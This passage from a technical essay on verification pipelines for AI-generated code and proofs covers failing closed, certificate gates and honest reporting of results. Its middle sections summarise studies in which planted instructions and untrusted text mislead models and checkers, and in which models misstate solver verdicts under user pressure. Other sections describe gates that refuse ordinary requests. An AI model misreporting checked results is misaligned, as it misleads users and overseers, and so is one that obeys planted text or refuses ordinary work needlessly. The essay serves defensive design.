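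To update a pin, the maintainers change the version everywhere it appears, including in the separate repository that handles submissions, and both probes must pass before the change goes in. They also rerun some attack tests by hand, including the earlier attempt to replace build output.

The probes also run before every evaluation, even when no pin has changed, because the evaluations run on hosted machines labelled `ubuntu-latest`, a label that moves to newer systems over time. The probes test a small imitation of a real submission, and LeanEval warns that they could miss a fault if comparator's real sandbox settings diverged from the imitation's. A pipeline that uses another sandbox program, as LeanEval now does, needs the same kind of probe.

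### A judge whose reply nobody can read

*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which one model extracts the requirements from a user's request and other models then make a decision. In one version, a language-model checker reviews the decision before the system acts on it. If the harness cannot parse the checker's reply, it counts the reply as no objection, and the decision goes ahead.

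Chen and colleagues state this openly. They wanted the baseline to behave like a monitor that produced no verdict, and they would have stopped the study if more than 10% of replies in the pilot had been unparseable. This is reasonable in an experiment, but in a working pipeline it would let anyone obtain an approval by garbling the judge's reply, perhaps with an oddly formatted candidate.

Guan and colleagues handle the same fault safely in the judge they compare with FinVerify. If their harness cannot parse the judge's reply, it queries the judge once more, and it records an abstention if it cannot parse the second reply either. A pipeline should do the same and accept only an explicit approval in a fixed field.

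The code-based checks in *Signed but Not Safe* fail closed. In the strictest version, code signs the extracted list of requirements, and an invalid signature stops the run before any other model acts. Code then tests the final decision against each requirement. The models get one chance to repair a violation, and if any remains, the system abstains.

### The costs of failing closed

#### Lost work

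Defences with the same safety score can differ widely in how much harmless work they let through. *The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) tested two sets of defences for an AI agent against the same attacks, and both reduced the attack success rate to zero. A confirmation gate combined with strict limits on each action let through all 20 harmless tasks, while a warning in the prompt combined with a keyword filter let through none. Twenty tasks is a small sample, but a difference that large is very unlikely to be chance.

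The number of refusals is a poor measure of lost work, because some of the refused work would have been wrong. With no attacker present, Chen and colleagues' strictest version, using the model Qwen3-8B, abstained in 39.6% of runs and produced a correct decision in 43.8%, the same share as a version with no checks. The strict version acted on a wrong decision in 14.6% of runs, compared with 56.2% for the unchecked one, so nearly all the abstentions replaced wrong decisions.

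That favourable result depends on the model. With gpt-oss-20b, the strict version completed 28.7 percentage points fewer tasks correctly than the unchecked one, averaged over runs with and without attacks. This model made few mistakes without attacks, so the checks had fewer to catch.

Chen and colleagues also tested a gate on the list of requirements before the system signs it. The gate blocked every wrong decision that a planted instruction had caused, but also refused many ordinary requests:

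| Model | Ordinary requests refused | Change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 45.8% | −8.3 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | −2.8 points |
| gemma-4-12b | 22.2% | 0.0 points |

The right-hand column shows the actual loss in completed work, although users still have to deal with every refusal. The perfect blocking rate is a best case, because Chen and colleagues wrote the gate's word lists from the same templates that the attacks used.

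Each extra required check can increase the share of correct candidates that don't get a pass. If each of five required checks has an independent 2% chance of failing to finish on a correct candidate, the gate withholds the pass from 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, of correct candidates. Rerunning a check after a crash or a lost connection avoids much of this loss.

#### Stalled checkers

If every failure blocks a pass, an attacker can stop work by causing failures. In one of Chen and colleagues' attacks, an intermediary rewrote a requirement as it passed between two models. The signed version of the system detected the change and abstained in 97.9% of runs, so the attacker stopped almost all the work. Without a signature, the system acted on a wrong decision in 79.2% of runs. Halting is usually better than acting on a wrong decision, because operators notice a halt.

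A candidate can also stall a checker by being very slow to verify. The harness should give each check its own time limit and count the time against whoever submitted the candidate, so that one user cannot delay the others. In *Bounded Loops*, the checker's time limit is separate from the run's, so a slow model cannot use up the time needed for the check. The two limits are equal by default, so a run can take up to twice its declared time.

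#### Overloaded reviewers

FinVerify abstained on 67 of 357 claims in Agent Finance Reasoning, or 18.8%. At that rate, a company that checked 1,000 claims a day would leave 188 for human reviewers, or about 31 hours of work if each took ten minutes. Tired reviewers may approve claims without reading them, which would bring back the false passes that the abstentions were meant to prevent.

Most inconclusive results do not need a reviewer. The harness can rerun a check that crashed, and it can return a timed-out candidate to the user as unverified. Only cases that a person could settle, such as an unclear requirement, should go into the review queue.

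Zhu and Wang list queue flooding as a separate attack and recommend limiting how many requests each user can make. They also warn that detailed error messages help an attacker adjust the next attempt, which is another reason to cap the attempts in a repair loop.

#### Pressure to override

People who run into too many pointless blocks will look for a way around them, and a badly chosen time limit can easily create such blocks. All 69 tasks in Bhardwaj and colleagues' collection declared a time limit, but the harness checked it only between attempts. One task with a 120-second limit spent over 300 seconds on a single attempt.

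When Bhardwaj and colleagues began enforcing the time limits, they found that 65 tasks allowed a total of 60 seconds for up to ten attempts. A real model took a median of 48.3 seconds for one attempt, so most runs would have stopped after the first attempt or during the second. A busy operator might well have switched the limits off. The team instead used its measurements to set new limits of 90 seconds per permitted attempt, plus a small reserve. For every limit, they now ask which test would fail if someone deleted the code that enforces it.

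When a person overrides a block, as with the urgent security patch, the verdict should stay "inconclusive" and the record should say who made the decision and why. If the person instead supplies something missing, such as an approval of the specification, the gate has to run again. In Zhu and Wang's design, the gateway must reload the current facts and decide again after an approval, but they tested only the steps before approval. None of these studies measured how often people override a block.

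### `Largest` through a timeout, a crash and a pass

Suppose the job for `Largest` has three required checks: the comparison with the approved specification, Dafny's proof, and twelve held-out tests. Each run starts with the sandbox probe. The record for the job might look like this:

```text
run  candidate  probe  specification  Dafny             tests     verdict
1    A          ok     matches        time limit        not run   inconclusive
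2    B          ok     matches        no result         not run   inconclusive
3    B          ok     matches        Largest verified  12 of 12  pass
```

In run 1, the model has written a correct loop with a needlessly complicated invariant, and Z3 runs out of time. Dafny's summary looks roughly like this:

```text
Dafny program verifier finished with 0 verified, 0 errors, 1 time out
```

The gate reads the outcome for `Largest` from the structured log and returns "inconclusive" because the outcome is neither a success nor a failure. A search for "0 errors" would have led to a pass here. The harness reports the timeout to the model, which simplifies the invariant to produce candidate B.

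In run 2, the machine runs out of memory and the operating system stops Dafny. The log ends in the middle of a line, so the gate has no finished result and the verdict is again "inconclusive". There is no evidence yet that the candidate caused the crash, so the harness does not ask the model for a revision. It runs Dafny on the same candidate again, with a new run number and an empty output folder. If Dafny crashed a second time, the harness would stop and alert an operator, because the candidate might be causing the crash.

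In run 3, Dafny exits normally, and its log has exactly one entry, a success for `Largest`. The harness compiles the program and runs it in the sandbox, where all twelve tests on the list run and succeed. Every result has the current run number and the checksum for candidate B, so the gate returns a pass for that candidate.

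## Reporting no more than was checked

The gate records a pass for candidate B, but users usually read a sentence about the result instead, and the model or person who writes it can turn a correct result into a false claim. For example, it would be accurate to write "Dafny proved that `Largest` meets its approved specification", but not "`Largest` works for every list", because the specification excludes empty lists.

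### The narration gap

Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, divide a pipeline built around a solver into three components:

- **Formalization:** a language model translates the user's question into a logical formula.
- **Decision:** a solver works out whether any values make the formula true, and a separate program checks the certificate for its answer.
- **Narration:** a language model turns the solver's answer into the sentence that the user reads.

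Earlier research had concentrated on formalization and decision. In symbols, the loop runs from the question q to the final answer a:

q → φ → (v, c) → v → a

Here φ is the formula, v is the solver's answer ("sat" or "unsat") and c is the certificate. The certificate proves that v is correct for φ. It cannot cover a, the sentence the model writes afterwards, so that sentence can be false even when the certificate is valid.

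The conclusion is also easy to reverse by mistake, because the formula in these experiments describes a counterexample to the property the user asked about. "Unsat" therefore means that the property holds, and "sat" means that it fails.

Huang and Deng tested five open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. They first gave each model the checked answer, along with a message from a user who was fairly sure of the opposite. Llama-3.1-8B contradicted the solver in 62% of runs, Qwen-2.5-14B in 23% and Gemma-3-12B in 17%. gpt-oss-20B never did, and DeepSeek-R1-8B ran out of time trying to re-solve the problem itself.

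These are the rates without a certificate gate. With the gate, the system's answer was always correct, because the user received the checker's result instead of the model's. If the harness had checked the certificate but still let the model write the answer, the model could have contradicted the certificate just as often.

The second experiment placed untrusted text supporting the wrong conclusion inside the formula or in a note beside it. The models reported the wrong conclusion in 61% of 480 runs. A system prompt that warned them about untrusted text cut this to 14%, but text written to counter the warning raised it to 43%. gpt-oss, which had never given in to the user, was misled most often, in 91% of its runs without the warning.

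In 57% of the wrong reports, the model restated the solver's answer correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion. A monitor that compares only the restated answer with the record would miss all of these. Huang and Deng argue that the models were not simply obeying commands, because one of the most effective texts contained none. That argument is weak, since that text included a polite request for a particular wording, but the user is misled whether or not the models were obeying.

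The models were small and the planted texts were artificial, so these rates are a poor guide to current frontier models. The recommended fix, having a program print the conclusion instead of the model, does not depend on the rates. To catch every wrong conclusion, a monitor has to work out the right one from the solver's answer, and a program that can do this can also print it.

### "Verified" without its scope

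A sentence can report the right verdict and still overstate what was checked. Koomullil distinguishes *computational verification*, which shows that an output meets a stated specification given the pipeline's inputs, from *semantic verification*, which would show that the output is right about the world. A computational check might calculate how much of a legal brief has support in the retrieved documents, but it could not show that the brief is legally sound. Because "verified" can describe either kind, readers can easily assume the stronger one.

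For `Largest`, the missing scope could be any of the following:

| Wording | What it leaves out | Wording that the record supports |
|---|---|---|
| "`Largest` is verified" | The statement | "`Largest` returns an element of the list, and no element is greater" |
| "It works for every list" | An assumption | "It does so for every list with at least one element" |
| "Dafny verified it" | The versions | "Dafny 4.11.0 with Z3 4.12.1 verified it" |
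| "The program you downloaded is verified" | The unchecked parts | "Dafny verified the source, and the compiled program passed twelve tests" |

Unstated conditions can also inflate a count of successes. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) ran five earlier methods for proving that systems such as robots and vehicles are stable or safe. Under the methods' own conditions, 19 of 51 systems were verified by at least one method. Some of those conditions were looser than the exact ones, for example by leaving out a small region around the system's resting point. Only 11 of the 19 results met the exact conditions. The other eight systems may still be stable or safe, but the evidence for them was weaker than "verified" suggests.

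People also overclaim this way without a model's help. In October 2025, OpenAI manager Kevin Weil wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing papers. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists the problems, marks one "open" when he does not know of a solution. GPT-5's search was useful, but Weil's announcement presented the results as new proofs.

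### Formalized and unformalized mathematics

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI describes Lean formalizations of "many of the proofs" and promises more. About 42% of the main results have a Lean formalization, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI acknowledges some unformalized results could contain problems.

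This distinction is useful only if readers can see it for each result. Every result in an earlier OpenAI release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, had a Lean certificate, so a single label could cover them all. A figure of 42% for a whole collection does not help someone reading one paper from it.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases changing the statements or hypotheses as well as the proofs. The repository keeps earlier versions public, so a reader who relied on one can see what changed.

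Outside confirmation has been limited. The independent advisory group OpenAI consulted about the release had not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still described mixed reviews and unresolved doubts. It cites Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician, who expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious. He is mainly concerned about the proofs without a Lean version.

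Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. Selecting from thousands of attempts can select errors, as in a retry loop, especially among the unformalized results.

#### A verified theorem with an unverified paper

Even describing a result as "formalized in Lean" can overstate what was checked. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's September paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, with its Lean proof. One lemma in OpenAI's paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean result is weaker because it needs five more. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean proof differ in both a bound and the argument for it.

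Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the main theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. OpenAI responded that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. If so, the Lean proof supports the theorem but does not check the argument in the paper.

Bastounis and colleagues give an example using the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. A faulty proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, although the expression equals 1 there. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), and neither factor can be negative when x ≥ −1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write the faulty proof in Lean, it produced a proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it. The user could truthfully report that Lean had verified the theorem,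 but not that it had verified the original proof.

They also argue that no algorithm can translate mathematical prose faithfully in every case, but a mathematician can still compare one paper with its Lean code. Until someone does, an accurate label would be "Lean accepted a proof of this formal statement; nobody has checked that it follows the paper."

### What a reusable certificate holds

LLM2Cert shows what a certificate has to contain if other people are to repeat the check. In one of its examples, a system has two changing quantities, x₁ and x₂. It starts within 0.6 of the point (0, 0), and every state within 1 of the point (2, 2) is unsafe. A language model proposes a rule for controlling the system and a *barrier function*, which is meant to separate the starting states from the unsafe ones:

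W = 1 − x₁² − x₂²

Cao and colleagues' software turns this proposal into four obligations:

1. The control rule stays within its permitted limits.
2. W is at least 0 at every starting state.
3. W is below 0 at every unsafe state.
4. Wherever W equals 0, the system's motion makes W increase.

The second and third obligations are easy to confirm by hand. At the start, x₁² + x₂² is at most 0.36, so W is at least 0.64. Every unsafe state is at least 2√2 − 1, or about 1.83, from (0, 0), so W is below −2.3 there. The fourth obligation rules out the system crossing from the safe side to the unsafe side. Solvers proved the first three, but the only solver suitable for the fourth reached its 30-second limit. A model then wrote a Lean proof of the fourth, which passed on the third attempt.

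The proposal and its obligations stay fixed during this search. Every obligation needs either an "unsat" result from a solver or a Lean proof without placeholders or extra axioms, and a timeout leaves it unresolved. LLM2Cert verified 81 of 105 systems this way. Solvers settled 253 of the 296 obligations behind those results, and Lean proofs settled the other 43.

The certificate should record which method settled each obligation, because the method determines who can repeat the check and what they have to trust.

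| Evidence | What to store | Who can check it again |
|---|---|---|
| Lean proof | Trusted statement, exported proof, permitted axioms | Anyone with a compatible kernel |
| Solver result without a stored proof | Exact input and settings | Anyone who can run the solver, but they have to trust it |
| Held-out tests | Tests, compiled program, results | The operators, or an auditor who keeps the tests secret |
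| Language-model judge's verdict | Prompt, evidence, full reply | Only someone with access to the same model, and the new reply may differ |

Every row also needs exact software versions. *Formalization of the Galerkin Construction for the Two-Dimensional Navier–Stokes Equations in Lean* (2026), for example, specifies Lean 4.30.0-rc1 and the exact Mathlib revision. A reader can see that this Lean version predates the summer's kernel fixes and replay the proof with a newer one.

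Outsiders cannot repeat a check if the issuer withholds the evidence. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, is mathematically well founded. OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, according to Hindustan Times. The proof may be correct, but outsiders had no evidence for it beyond OpenAI's announcement.

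Koomullil's *Universal Assurance Card* proposes packaging such evidence with each model response. Each card gives a verdict of Certified, Partial, Residue or Abstain, and has other fields including scope, evidence, freshness and origin. For a residue, the system removes the claims it cannot certify, keeps the most valuable set that remains, and logs what it removed. The user gets a shorter answer that the checks support.

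A separate policy determines whether a card is good enough for a particular use, so a hospital could refuse a card that is acceptable for a search tool. This division is sensible because the evidence stays the same while the harm from an error varies with the use. But Koomullil had specified the card without compiling it as part of his Lean code, and his two worked examples use invented values. The proposal still needs a test in a real pipeline.

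### Why a signature does not make a report true

Operators can sign a report so that readers know where it came from. In a design by Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, the organisation that runs an AI agent signs a hash of each output it releases. A hash is a short checksum of the exact bytes. The agent never holds the signing key. In simplified form, the recipient's check is

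valid = Verify(public key, hash(report), signature)

If someone changes a single character of the report, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. But the check does not run `Largest` or Dafny, so if the operators signed the false sentence "`Largest` works for empty lists", the signature would still be valid.

Liu and Yu acknowledge that if an attacker manipulates the agent, the signature still correctly records that the organisation released the manipulated output. Their prototype also signs a label for how much of a session a record covers, such as one turn or one tool call, but it does not verify that the label is right.

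A signature is still useful because it stops anyone from changing "inconclusive" to "pass" undetected, as long as the key is secret and the signing software works correctly. It should cover the whole report. If it covered only the verdict, someone could delete the assumptions without invalidating the signature.

### The report for `Largest`

The report below continues the example from the previous section. The version numbers and checksums are invented, and a real report would print each checksum in full.

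```text
VERDICT: PASS
All 3 required checks succeeded for candidate B.
This result covers only the specification and tests listed below.

REQUIREMENT
  User's words:  Write and verify a function that returns the
                 largest number in a list.
  Restatement:   The list contains whole numbers and is not empty.
  Approval:      The user confirmed the restatement.

EXACT SPECIFICATION                           sha256 41d7...e2
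  method Largest(s: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
    requires |s| > 0
    ensures m in s
    ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |s| ==> s[k] <= m
  Approval:      A reviewer compared it with the restatement.

CANDIDATE
  B                                           sha256 9c2e...70

CHECKS RUN (run 3, sandbox probe succeeded)
  Specification  matches the approved text
  Dafny 4.11.0 with Z3 4.12.1                 Largest verified
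  Held-out tests on the compiled program      12 of 12 passed

ASSUMPTIONS
  The approved specification expresses what the user needs.
  Every caller supplies a list with at least one element.
  Dafny, Boogie, Z3, the harness, the operating system and
  the hardware worked correctly.

ATTEMPTS MADE
  2 candidates, 3 runs
  Run 1, candidate A: Dafny reached its time limit
  Run 2, candidate B: Dafny stopped without a result
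  Run 3, candidate B: all required checks succeeded

NOT CHECKED
  Empty lists and numbers with a fractional part
  The compiled program on inputs other than the 12 tests
  Speed and memory use
  Whether code in other languages calls Largest correctly
```

The user asked for the largest "number", but `seq<int>` allows only whole numbers, a choice that is easy to miss without the restatement. Someone who needs to compare prices with decimals can see from the report that this program is unsuitable, even though its proof is valid.

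A fixed program writes the opening lines from the gate's record:

```text
verdict_text(record):
    if record.verdict == PASS:
        return "VERDICT: PASS. All {number} required checks
                succeeded for candidate {candidate}. This result
                covers only the specification and tests listed below."
    if record.verdict == REJECT:
        return "VERDICT: REJECT. The check {check} found a fault
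                in candidate {candidate}."
    return "VERDICT: INCONCLUSIVE. The required checks did not
            establish whether candidate {candidate} is correct."
```

The last line also handles a damaged or unknown value, so neither can produce the wording for a pass. The harness supplies the values in braces from its own lists, because a model that could choose the candidate's name could put a misleading sentence there. For the same reason, the program copies the specification exactly instead of asking a model to summarise it.

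The operators write the list of unchecked parts when they set up the job, and update it whenever they change the checks. If a required field is empty, the program issues no report until someone fills it in. A pipeline that relies on a language-model judge should add the judge's measured error rates.

Many users will still want a plain-language explanation. A model can write one, but it belongs below the report under a label such as "Model-written explanation, not checked". If a notification has room for only one line, the harness should again use a fixed template to send "Dafny proof and 12 tests passed for candidate B; see report for limits".
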